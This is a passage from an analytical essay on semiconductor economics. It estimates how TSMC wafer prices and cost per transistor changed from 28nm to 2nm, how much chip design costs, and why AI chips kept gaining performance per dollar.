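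Yeric added that forecasters had often declared Moore's law over because they took early data from a new node too seriously and underestimated how much a foundry improves with volume. For example, he said, much of the worry concerned the cost of repeated patterning, but the next generation of printing machines would be 50% faster.

He also showed that the answer depends on how many chips a company makes. Cost per transistor kept falling at a healthy rate for a design that sells 100 million units, but the trend was much flatter for one that sells 300,000. This is because some costs, such as masks and the rising cost of design, are the same however many chips a company sells.

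Flamm uses the same point to explain how Intel and its critics could both be right. He estimates that a mask set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130nm node in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14nm. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the 14nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the production cost of each wafer, which he otherwise puts at roughly $6,000 to $10,000. Spread over 100,000 wafers, they add only $100 to $180. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, and scores of its models shared a single design and mask set. Flamm suspects that many of the charts showing rising costs included masks and design, while Intel's index left out at least the design.

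He considered other explanations less likely. The size of Intel's factories can't be the reason, because TSMC's are just as large. Intel might have had better technology than everyone else, but its later delays at 10nm make it hard to believe that such a lead lasted long.

The high-volume version is more relevant for AI chips. At 60 large chips per wafer, a million chips take about 17,000 wafers, enough to make the masks a modest part of the cost. A start-up that sells 50,000 chips needs only about 830 wafers, so masks make up a much larger share of its cost.

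### What chip prices showed

Since costs are secret, Flamm looked for the slowdown in prices. In a competitive market, sellers eventually have to pass on any fall in their costs, so if transistors were still getting 20% to 30% cheaper to make each year, chip prices should have been falling at least that fast.

Price declines for memory chips and processors slowed or stopped in the 2010s. According to Bank of Korea figures, export prices for DRAM, the main memory in computers, fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016. For flash memory, which stores data on phones and solid-state drives, the annual fall slowed from 27% to 13%. The US government's price index for microprocessors fell by about half each year in the late 1990s but by only 3% a year between 2011 and 2015. Flamm's quality-adjusted price index for Intel's desktop processors fell 73% a year around the turn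 of the century and 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

The most relevant data are Byrne, Kovak and Michaels's quality-adjusted foundry prices, which fell 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010. The series ends in 2010, just before 28nm chips reached the market, so it shows that the decline had slowed before the supposed stall but not whether it stopped.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel read the microprocessor prices differently. They argued that after 2006 Intel kept list prices steady and gave large customers secret discounts on older chips, so list prices did not show the real decline. When they used only newly introduced processors, they found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year both before and after 2008.

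Flamm used retail prices to test whether Intel had begun to discount older chips heavily. If it had, retail prices should have fallen further and further below list prices as the chips aged. He compared 1,580 monthly prices for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010 and found that the relationship between retail and list prices did not change after 2006. This weakens the hidden-discount theory but doesn't rule it out, because the disputed discounts went to large computer makers, not shops' customers. The 40% figure also depends heavily on measuring quality with benchmark scores, whereas Flamm used a longer list of the chip's characteristics.

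Even if list prices were accurate, they would be weak evidence of Intel's costs in these years. From about 2010 Intel set out to raise its profit margins, and AMD was too weak to stop it. By then three companies made most of the world's DRAM. In markets with so little competition, prices could stop falling because costs have stopped falling or because sellers no longer have to pass on the savings.

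### Price, cost and the AI boom

The same problem affects today's foundry prices even more. TSMC has almost no competition in making the most advanced AI chips, and demand exceeds what it can supply. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 50.5% in the third quarter of 2014 (TSMC 2014) and 47.6% in the third quarter of 2019 (TSMC 2019). It had risen to 59.5% by the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC 2025) and reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC 2026).

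Manufacturing costs were therefore 52.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 32.3% in mid-2026. With its 2026 costs and its 2019 margin, TSMC would have charged customers 38% less. Part of that gap comes from fuller factories and cheaper old equipment, but a good deal of it comes from the higher prices customers will pay during a shortage.

*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that TSMC would raise prices again in 2027, by 5% to 10% for advanced nodes, plus another 10% to 15% for customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips. By November, chip designers were hearing that wafer prices at TSMC and other foundries would rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Such increases raise the price of a transistor even when the process hasn't changed, so they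 reflect supply and demand in 2027 and are almost no evidence about the returns to research.

By contrast, the start of 2nm production was the main reason TSMC's gross margin slipped to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, as 张 reported in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, a Chinese news story on the results. 2nm grew from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third. If the new node caused the whole drop, these figures are consistent with a gross margin of roughly 43% on 2nm and 68% on everything else.

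This would mean that a transistor currently costs TSMC some 80% more to make at 2nm than at 3nm, even if customers pay about the same for both. The estimate is crude, because exchange rates and other factors also affect the margin. It is also the kind of early figure Yeric warned about, since 2nm factories are full of new machines and their defect rates have yet to come down. But it shows that price can differ widely from cost, and that using price to estimate cost makes a node look too cheap in its first year.

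### The 2nm node

Whether cost per transistor falls from 3nm to 2nm depends on wafer prices, and a modest disagreement about them is enough to reverse the answer. TSMC says N2P, a 2nm process, has 1.15 times the chip density of N3E, a 3nm process. This figure is for a mixture of logic, memory and other circuits, so it is lower than the 1.2 times that TSMC gives for logic alone.

In October 2025 the trade magazine EE Times reported a rumour that 2nm wafers would cost at least 50% more than 3nm ones, about $30,000 rather than $20,000. TrendForce, a market research firm, then cited supply-chain sources who also put the 2nm price at about $30,000, but said 3nm wafers were already selling for $25,000 to $27,000, so the increase was only 10% to 20%.

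With 15% more transistors per wafer, the price of each transistor changes as follows:

- If the wafer costs 10% more, 1.10/1.15 = 0.96, a fall of 4%.
- If it costs 20% more, 1.20/1.15 = 1.04, a rise of 4%.
- If it costs 50% more, 1.50/1.15 = 1.30, a rise of 30%.

The two accounts agree on the price of 2nm wafers but differ on 3nm. The higher 3nm price seems more likely for 2026, because the $20,000 figure resembles older reports. TechPowerUp, for example, put 3nm wafers at "$20,000 or more" and expected their average price to rise in 2025. TrendForce also reported that TSMC would raise 3nm prices by a further single-digit percentage in 2026, which would narrow the gap. On these numbers, the price per transistor is about the same at 2nm as at 3nm.

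PhoneArena, drawing on EE Times, noted that a 50% increase would have made 2nm the first major node at which the wafer price per transistor rose. This implies that it had not risen at any earlier major node, including 20nm, which is hard to reconcile with Or-Bach's account.

The next process could be worse for cost per transistor. TSMC's A16, due after N2P, offers at most 1.10 times N2P's chip density, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 per wafer. If both figures hold, each transistor will cost at least 36% more than on a $30,000 2nm wafer. Buyers would be paying for an 8% to 10% gain in speed and a 15% to 20% saving in power.

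### Rebuilding the series from 28nm to 2nm

Published estimates allow a rough reconstruction of the whole period. CSET's 2020 report on AI chips modelled TSMC's price per wafer as $2,891 for 28nm, $3,984 for 16nm, $9,346 for 7nm and $16,988 for 5nm. TechPowerUp reported that the price of a 4nm wafer was rising from $18,000 to about $20,000 in 2025. The 3nm and 2nm prices come from TrendForce's account, using the middle of its range for 3nm.

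Density figures are easier to find but come in several incompatible versions. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* measured the dimensions of a 5nm chip and calculated 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre of logic, 1.52 times the 7nm figure. A post on the SemiWiki forum applies a similar formula to later nodes and gets 143 million for 4nm and 182 million for the comparable version of 3nm. Applying TSMC's 15% gain to the 3nm figure gives 209 million at 2nm. For older nodes, dividing the 7nm figure by TSMC's advertised threefold gain gives 30 million at 16nm, and the CSET model implies that 16nm is about 1.9 times as dense as 28nm.

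A 300mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Ignoring defects and the wasted edge, the price of a billion transistors works out as follows:

| Node | Price per wafer | Million transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $2,891 | 16 | $2.6 |
| 16nm | $3,984 | 30 | $1.9 |
| 7nm | $9,346 | 91 | $1.5 |
| 5nm | $16,988 | 138 | $1.7 |
| 4nm | $20,000 | 143 | $2.0 |
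| 3nm | $26,000 | 182 | $2.0 |
| 2nm | $30,000 | 209 | $2.0 |

The price per transistor fell by about 43% between 28nm and 7nm, which TSMC launched about seven years apart. That is a fall of about 8% a year. At the old rate of 20% to 30% a year, the price would have fallen by 80% to 90%. The decline had slowed sharply but hadn't stopped. The estimate probably understates the decline, because CSET's prices are for 2020, when 28nm equipment had lost most of its value and 7nm equipment was still fairly new. Comparing the nodes at the same age would show a larger fall.

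Whether the price per transistor rose from 7nm to 5nm depends on which density estimate is used. A 5nm wafer cost 1.82 times as much as a 7nm wafer. Angstronomics compared individual circuits and measured a density gain of 1.52 times, which makes a transistor 20% more expensive. TSMC laid out the same processor core in both technologies and advertised a gain of about 1.8 times, which would leave the price unchanged. If the advertised threefold gain from 16nm to 7nm is overstated to the same degree, the fall in price from 28nm to 7nm was closer to a third than to 43%.

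The last three rows are the most reliable comparison because their prices date from about the same time. Their costs per transistor are within 3% of each other. A 5% price increase at 3nm and 4nm during 2026 would make 2nm the cheapest of the three by 2% to 4%. The current figure is nearly 40% higher than the 2020 figure for 7nm, but US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 dollars, a billion transistors at 2nm cost about $1.6, which is between the figures for 7nm and 5nm.

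In this series, cost per transistor falls more slowly until about 7nm and has stalled since then, with no clear reversal so far. Or-Bach was right that the historical rate had ended by 28nm but, on these estimates, wrong that 28nm transistors would remain the cheapest. Shah's flat line fairly describes the nodes since 7nm. It may also hold for earlier nodes if his chart covered chips with a lot of memory, because the table uses logic densities, which make every node look better than it would on a real processor.

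These are prices, however, and TSMC's margin grew as they stopped falling. If the price per transistor is the same as in 2019 and manufacturing takes 32% of it instead of 52%, then the cost of making a transistor has fallen by 38% in about seven years. That would be nearly 7% a year, almost the same slow rate as between 28nm and 7nm. The company-wide margin is a poor guide to any one node, and the low margin on 2nm suggests that this calculation overstates the fall in cost at the leading edge. It is fairly well established that the price per transistor stopped falling, but not that the manufacturing cost did.

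A forecaster should also treat this slowdown differently from the end of voltage reduction. Voltage reduction ended because thermodynamics limits how far leakage can be controlled, but no physical law fixes the price of a wafer. Researchers kept delivering denser chips, but each gain in density needed more steps and more expensive machines than the last, until the extra expense used up nearly all of the saving. This looks much more like diminishing returns. If progress is measured by the price of a transistor, r has been close to zero since about 7nm, though some of that stall would reverse without any research if TSMC had a serious competitor.

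## The rising cost of designing a chip

Cost per transistor leaves out the cost of design, which a company pays once, before it sells any chips. The most widely repeated estimates put the cost of designing a chip at about $51 million at the 28nm node, $298 million at 7nm, $542 million at 5nm and $725 million at 2nm. This fourteenfold rise is weaker evidence of diminishing returns to chip research than it appears, because the estimates describe an unusual project and much of the rise comes from chips having more transistors to design.

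### What the money pays for

Engineers first design the chip's architecture by deciding which blocks it will contain, how much memory each one gets and how data will move between them. They then describe the chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that a company writes only 20% to 30% of this code specially for the chip. The rest comes from its earlier designs or from blocks it licenses, such as processor cores from Arm.

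Verification means checking that the design works, by simulating it on millions of inputs and proving mathematically that critical parts can't fail. It takes up to 70% of a project's effort, according to Wong and colleagues. Companies put so much effort into it because fixing a mistake found after manufacturing takes months and requires at least some new masks. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, Intel needed six revisions to ship its Ice Lake server chip and was on the twelfth version of the next one, Sapphire Rapids, in mid-2022.

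Software then turns the code into a physical layout, which the foundry prints using a set of masks. At the leading edge, a set has more than 60 layers. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90nm to 45nm nodes, more than $1 million at 28nm, more than $10 million at 7nm and close to $40 million at 3nm. Meanwhile, other teams write the software that customers need to use the chip.

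### Where the estimates come from

All four figures come from IBS, the consultancy behind many of the charts that show cost per transistor rising after 28nm. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* (Bauer, Burkacky and colleagues, 2020) helped spread them by charting IBS's numbers from 65nm to 5nm. *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?* (Adrian, 2025) dates the 5nm figure to 2018, but a white paper from the design-software company Synopsys credits it to a 2023 IBS talk.

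By then, lower estimates from IBS were also circulating. The table compares the popular figures with those in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* (about 2020) and ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* (2022). The last column comes from a presentation by the chip company Marvell, reproduced in VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022). Marvell probably took its numbers from IBS too, since its 2nm figure is almost identical to IBS's.

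| Node | Popular figure | Semiconductor Engineering | ETNews | Marvell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $51M | – | $40M | $43M |
| 7nm | $298M | $222M | $217M | $249M |
| 5nm | $542M | $436M | $416M | $449M |
| 3nm | – | $650M | $590M | $581M |
| 2nm | $725M | – | – | $724M |

The popular list therefore combines three older figures with a newer one, so the increase from 5nm to 2nm appears to be 34% rather than the 61% in Marvell's numbers.

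IBS's estimates also tend to fall as a node gets older. Adrian reports that IBS cut its figure for 16nm and 14nm from about $310 million to $106 million, and its figure for 28nm from about $85 million to $51 million. Some of this decline may reflect a real fall in design costs. The market research firm Semico estimated that the cost of repeating a complex design at 45nm would fall by 12.7% a year, according to CDRinfo. But a chart drawn at any one time compares early estimates for new nodes with later estimates for old ones, which makes the rise in cost from node to node look too steep.

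Shilov explains in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the 2nm estimate is for a fairly large chip designed from scratch, with no existing blocks to reuse and no AI design tools. Software accounts for $314 million and verification for $154 million, together nearly two-thirds of the total. Hardly any company designs a chip from scratch like this. Those that can afford such a chip already own many of the blocks and much of the software, and start-ups license what they can. ETNews describes the IBS figures as maximum costs.

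Some press reports give the $725 million a different meaning. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times published the figure in a 2025 story about TSMC's 2nm process. TechNode described it as the cost of bringing the process from research to mass production, while TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) described it as the cost of developing one 2nm chip.

TrendForce's reading is almost certainly right, because Marvell was already showing $724 million as a design cost in 2022. That is also far too little to develop a new process. Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, expects research on the 7A process to cost $8 billion to $10 billion and says that such costs have been rising by close to 30% per node. If 7A is three nodes after 2nm, the $10 billion figure implies about $4.5 billion for 2nm, six times as much as $724 million.

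### What real projects cost

Engineers have objected to these estimates for more than a decade. In 2014, Semiconductor Engineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* compared IBS's projection of up to $300 million for a leading-edge chip with actual costs of $20 million to $50 million for companies with many designs to reuse. SemiAnalysis, which calls the McKinsey chart incorrect, worked with several start-ups that made 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, between a sixth and a quarter of the popular figure. Those costs include all the software, design and first manufacturing.

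Few companies publish what they spend on a single chip, but Adapteva, a small processor company, has. Its founder, Olofsson (2014), wrote in *An Introduction to Semiconductor Economics* that its relatively simple Epiphany chips had cost less than $3 million over three years. Adrian reports that Achronix spent $150 million on its first chip, partly because the cost of a first project includes things that later projects can reuse.

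The largest projects can cost more than IBS's typical chip. Olofsson thought that Apple's phone processors and IBM's Cell had very likely cost over $1 billion each in total. *As Chip Design Costs Skyrocket, 3nm Process Node Is in Jeopardy* (2018) gave a range of $500 million to $1.5 billion for a 3nm chip, with the top figure for a high-end Nvidia graphics chip. The cost of a single chip is also hard to isolate at a company like Nvidia, because several products share the same architecture and software.

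The critics mostly dispute the level of the estimates, not the trend. Steve Carlson of the design-software company Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that reuse could bring a project down to $20 million, but that the curve had the same shape for most companies. Between 40nm and 28nm, Semico's estimates, which don't depend on IBS, rose 78% for silicon design and 102% for software, while total design cost in the McKinsey chart rose 39%. The evidence suggests that design costs have risen a lot, but that a typical project costs several times less than the headline figures.

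### Dividing a fixed cost

If a design costs $542 million, each chip has to recover:

- $10,840 if the company sells 50,000 chips
- $542 if it sells a million
- $5.42 if it sells 100 million

Spread over 100 million phones, a $542 million design costs about $5 per phone, which the phone maker will barely notice. A company that makes industrial sensors and needs a million chips at $20 each can't pay $542 per chip for the design, so it stays on an older node. Even at the $75 million that SemiAnalysis reports for start-ups, the design would add $75 to each chip.

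Small companies also have little bargaining power when they license parts of a design. Korean firms quoted by ETNews have to accept whatever price the foreign owners of 3nm design blocks ask. ETNews named only five companies that could then design chips at 3nm (Samsung, Qualcomm, Apple, Nvidia and AMD).

AI accelerators sell for enough to cover the cost of designing them. A million chips at the H100's price of $34,000 bring in $34 billion, so a $542 million design costs 1.6% of that revenue and a $1.5 billion design costs 4.4%. Sales on this scale are realistic for the market leaders. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia sold around half of them. A start-up that sells 50,000 accelerators has fewer chips over which to spread the cost, but a $75 million design adds only $1,500 to each. A serious bug is a greater danger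 to the start-up, because it could use up the company's money before it has anything to sell.

Companies that sell whole systems can justify design costs that chip sellers can't. Drew Wingard of Sonics, which supplied design blocks, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2014 that no chip company could earn back $500 million on one chip, but that the maker of a $600 device might consider that cheap if the chip raised sales by 10%. If the company already sells 20 million devices a year, a 10% increase would add $1.2 billion in annual sales. This helps explain why Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design AI chips for their own data centres.

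In March 2025 a TSMC executive said that customers would complete more 2nm designs in the first two years than they had at 3nm, as 魏 reported for the Taiwanese news site cnyes. TSMC was forecasting demand for its own product, and a count of designs doesn't show how many smaller customers gave up. But if design costs were choking off progress, we would expect fewer designs at each new node, so the forecast still suggests that enough buyers can pay.

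### Design cost and the return to research

Some of the cost of designing a chip is also research spending. For example, when Nvidia's engineers work out a better way to arrange the arithmetic units on a chip, their salaries count as both. Someone who uses rising design costs as separate evidence of diminishing returns may therefore be counting some of the same spending twice.

Suppose that cumulative research input, including design, quadruples while computation per dollar rises eightfold. Input has doubled twice and computation per dollar has doubled three times, so r is 1.5. The quadrupling already includes any growth in design spending, and computation per dollar also reflects the cost of design. A forecaster who then lowers r to 1 because chips have become so expensive to design is counting the same spending against research twice.

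Rising design costs would be new evidence against an estimate of r only if that estimate left design out of the research input. Even then, not all of the money is research, because masks are closer to a production expense and much of the software spending goes to adapting existing programs to a new chip.

Design cost per transistor is a better test, because newer chips have many more transistors to design. The next table shows Marvell's figures divided by the number of transistors that fit on 100 square millimetres, at the logic densities from the 28nm-to-2nm price comparison. It assumes the same chip area at every node.

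| Node | Design cost | Transistors on 100 mm² | Design cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $43M | 1.6 billion | 2.7 cents |
| 7nm | $249M | 9.1 billion | 2.7 cents |
| 5nm | $449M | 13.8 billion | 3.3 cents |
| 3nm | $581M | 18.2 billion | 3.2 cents |
| 2nm | $724M | 20.9 billion | 3.5 cents |

Nearly all of the seventeenfold rise in the cost of designing a chip disappears when that cost is divided by the number of transistors. The design cost per transistor was about the same at 7nm as at 28nm, and about 30% higher at 2nm.

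This is still worse than the earlier record. In the McKinsey chart, design cost rose from $28 million at 65nm to $50 million at 28nm. If density doubled at each of the two steps between them, design cost per transistor fell by 55%. On IBS's figures, design stopped getting cheaper per transistor at around 28nm, as we would expect if returns were diminishing.

I would be wrong to lean on the last few rows, however, if IBS's newest estimates are as inflated as its earlier ones were.

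A 40% cut, like the one IBS made to its 28nm figure, would lower the 2nm cost to 2.1 cents per transistor, below the 28nm level.

AI chips also need less design per transistor than most, because they repeat the same arithmetic units many times. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of logic silicon, according to Wong and colleagues. Even if it cost $1.5 billion to design, that would be about half a cent per transistor. Copying a unit takes little ingenuity, but each copy does useful arithmetic and so counts towards computation per dollar.

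Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%, so the effort needed to design a chip rises by about 25% a year (1.5/1.2) and doubles roughly every three years. These figures are hard to reconcile with IBS's. Productivity growth of 20% a year would cut the effort per unit of complexity by more than 80% in a decade, but IBS's design cost per transistor has hardly changed. Higher wages and the cost of software may explain part of the gap, and "complexity" may not mean transistor count.

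### AI tools in chip design

AI tools could change these costs. By 2026, AI agents could carry out most steps in designing a small chip. *Design Conductor* (2026) describes an agent that took a processor from a 219-word specification to a finished layout. Nobody had manufactured the processor, but in simulation it ran at 1.48 GHz, roughly on a par with an Intel Celeron from 2011, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

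The first version needed very precise instructions and had trouble with architecture and timing. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that an improved version had designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. In October, *RFChipAgent* (2026) described agents that chose, built and tuned a radio-frequency circuit in about two hours, using $156 of computing. The best design met every specification. These savings are large, but a single circuit or a simple processor is a tiny part of what goes into a leading AI chip.

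Evidence from commercial projects is more modest. Synopsys and AMD reported early reductions of 25% to 40% in the time one debugging process takes, according to Futurum's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. Synopsys also claims up to three times the productivity in some analog design work. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nvidia said two widely used verification programs ran 1.5 times faster on its new Vera processors. All these numbers come from companies that sell the tools or the hardware, and each covers one step of the design process. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* describes the technology as moving into practical use but "still early".

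A saving on one step has a limited effect on the whole budget. If verification takes 60% of a project's cost and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the total falls by 18%. With the effort per chip rising by 25% a year, the total would return to its original level in about eleven months.

No public figures show that total design budgets have fallen. Wong and colleagues, writing in May 2026, describe the reverse, with companies unable to hire verification engineers fast enough. The tools may still be saving engineering time. Wong and colleagues say that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars, more than the whole design, so a company has good reason to use any time it saves to launch sooner or attempt a more ambitious chip. The benefit would then be faster progress in chips, while budgets stayed the same or grew.

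Lower budgets are more likely among small companies, which can now attempt chips they could not have staffed before. But AI design tools don't make masks cheaper. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts a 2nm mask set at more than $30 million. That is about 4% of IBS's $725 million estimate, but it would be 40% to 60% of the $50 million to $75 million that the start-ups cited by SemiAnalysis spent on their entire 7nm projects.

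## Why AI chips kept getting cheaper per operation

The price of a transistor has barely changed since the 7nm node, and designing a chip costs several times what it did a decade ago. Yet buyers of AI chips have kept getting more computation per dollar, because designers found ways to do more arithmetic with each transistor and because transistors account for very little of an AI chip's price.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

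Epoch AI estimated the sales and prices of 24 AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It added up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divided the total by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000 trillion "bit-operations" a second either way. Switching to shorter numbers therefore raises the score only if halving the length more than doubles the speed.

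Average performance per dollar grew unevenly. From 2023 to mid-2024 it rose by only 6% a year, while most spending went to one chip, Nvidia's H100. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025 the switch was nearly complete, with Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 chips making up 79% of that quarter's spending, and the average rose only about 2% in the quarter.

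Export rules made the flat period look flatter. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, entered the figures in early 2024. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, average performance per dollar rose about 6% with the H20 included and about 15% without it.

The fitted rate also depends on the shape of the curve. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, or only about 40% a year. But a longer comparison supports the higher fitted rate. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times the work. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years.

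Peak performance is a rough guide to what buyers get, because real programs rarely run at the peak. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported that better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster on a set of standard training tasks (Dally 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*). The chip's peak rating stayed the same, so Epoch AI's measure would not include that gain.

Prices make performance per dollar harder to interpret. Epoch AI uses an H100 price of $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025. After adjusting for inflation, this cut raised the H100's performance per dollar by 25% with no change to the chip. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes the kind of profit Nvidia earns. With these prices, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while Nvidia's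 GB300 offers only 2.3 times. The prices cover only the chip or its module. As Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* points out, buyers also pay for servers, networks and buildings, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

### Why longer series show slower growth

Older estimates cover more years and mostly show slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* separates graphics chips for machine learning from graphics chips in general. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* includes one series for 91 chips at fixed 16-bit precision and another for the top chips. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) gives a single rate for AI hardware.

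| Series | Growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold in 2023–2025, operations × bits | 49% a year | 1.7 years |
| Graphics chips for machine learning | 39% a year | 2.1 years |
| Graphics chips at 16-bit precision | 35% a year | 2.3 years |
| Graphics chips in general | 32% a year | 2.5 years |
| AI hardware (Rahman) | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Top graphics chips | 26% a year | 3.0 years |

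Over ten years, the fastest rate in this table would multiply performance per dollar by 54, while a doubling every 2.5 years would multiply it by 16, so a forecaster's choice of rate matters.

Some of the difference comes from what each series measures. A series at fixed precision can miss the circuits chipmakers have added for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, tracks 32-bit arithmetic, which modern AI training mostly avoids. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit performance per chip rose 36% a year and that new number formats and matrix circuits brought further gains.

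The series also weight chips differently. Most older ones count each chip model once, however many units it sold, whereas the 2026 analysis weights chips by spending. That analysis covers only three years, with one big change of chip generation near the end. Its interval of 36% to 66% includes the 39% for machine-learning chips, so the analysis is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The slower rates rest on much more data, but the 2026 figure is closer to what AI companies bought.

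The choice of rate also changes estimates of how fast AI software improves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effect of competition and dividing by Rahman's hardware trend, they estimated that algorithms improved about threefold a year. If hardware improved by 49% a year instead of 30%, the same calculation gives about 2.6-fold. At either rate, cheaper operations explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices.

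### Where the extra operations came from

The best-known breakdown of AI chip progress is Dally's. In 2012 Nvidia's K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, and a decade later the H100 could do 4,000 trillion, a gain of about a thousandfold. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip that can do 20,000 trillion. He attributed the gains as follows:

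| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip | – | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Shorter number formats contributed the most. The K20X's figure is for 32-bit numbers, the H100's for 8-bit and the B200's for 4-bit. Neural networks still work well with shorter numbers because their answers depend on very many numbers, none of which has to be exact. Halving the length of the numbers cuts the work of multiplying them to about a quarter, because a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, about a sixteenth as much.

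The next factor, 12.5, comes mostly from circuits for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up a neural network. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. Nvidia's newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the overhead over much more arithmetic and reduces it to between 16% and 22% of the energy used by the arithmetic.

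Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Developers can often set many of a network's weights to zero without losing much accuracy. If two of every four weights are zero, Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip them and run twice as fast. This helps only if the developer has prepared the network that way.

The B200 is larger because it joins two separate pieces of silicon, called dies. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once, and a very fast link lets the two work as one chip.

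These gains are much smaller by Epoch AI's measure. The K20X's 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations a second equal 126 trillion bit-operations. Without sparsity, the H100 does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 trillion bit-operations, 127 times as many. The H100's price and performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data imply the same 16,000 trillion, so Epoch AI's 49% figure also excludes sparsity. By this measure, the B200's gain over the K20X falls from about 5,000-fold to about 320-fold.

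### How much did manufacturing contribute?

Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing is surprisingly low. The H100's process fits roughly 8.6 times as many transistors into the same area as the K20X's 28nm process, going by the densities in the earlier comparison of nodes. Dally doesn't define the factor, but it is closer to the improvement in power. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a threefold fall in power between 16nm and 5nm.

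The matrix circuits need so many transistors that no 28nm chip of the H100's size could hold as many multipliers, however Nvidia arranged them. If density accounts for a factor of 8.6 in the 127-fold gain in bit-operations, a factor of about 15 remains for design, higher clock rates and any increase in area. Design still contributes more than density, but by much less than in Dally's table. Dally may also be inclined to credit design, because he leads research at Nvidia, which sells designs and buys its manufacturing from TSMC.

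Statistical evidence attributes more of the progress to manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examined 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. But it measured 32-bit arithmetic and left out matrix circuits, so it excluded the two largest items on Dally's list. Smaller transistors also make room for more cores, so the effects of transistor size and core count are hard to separate.

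### Memory and the links between chips

Arithmetic circuits are useful only if data reaches them in time. The H100 can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.4 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to do about 290 operations on each byte it reads to keep those circuits busy. Training usually reaches this ratio by processing many examples together. When a chatbot writes a reply for a few users, most of the circuits can sit idle because the chip may do only one or two operations per byte, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC.

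Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Wing VC estimates that between the A100 and Rubin, the speed of low-precision arithmetic increased at least 56-fold, while memory bandwidth increased 11-fold.

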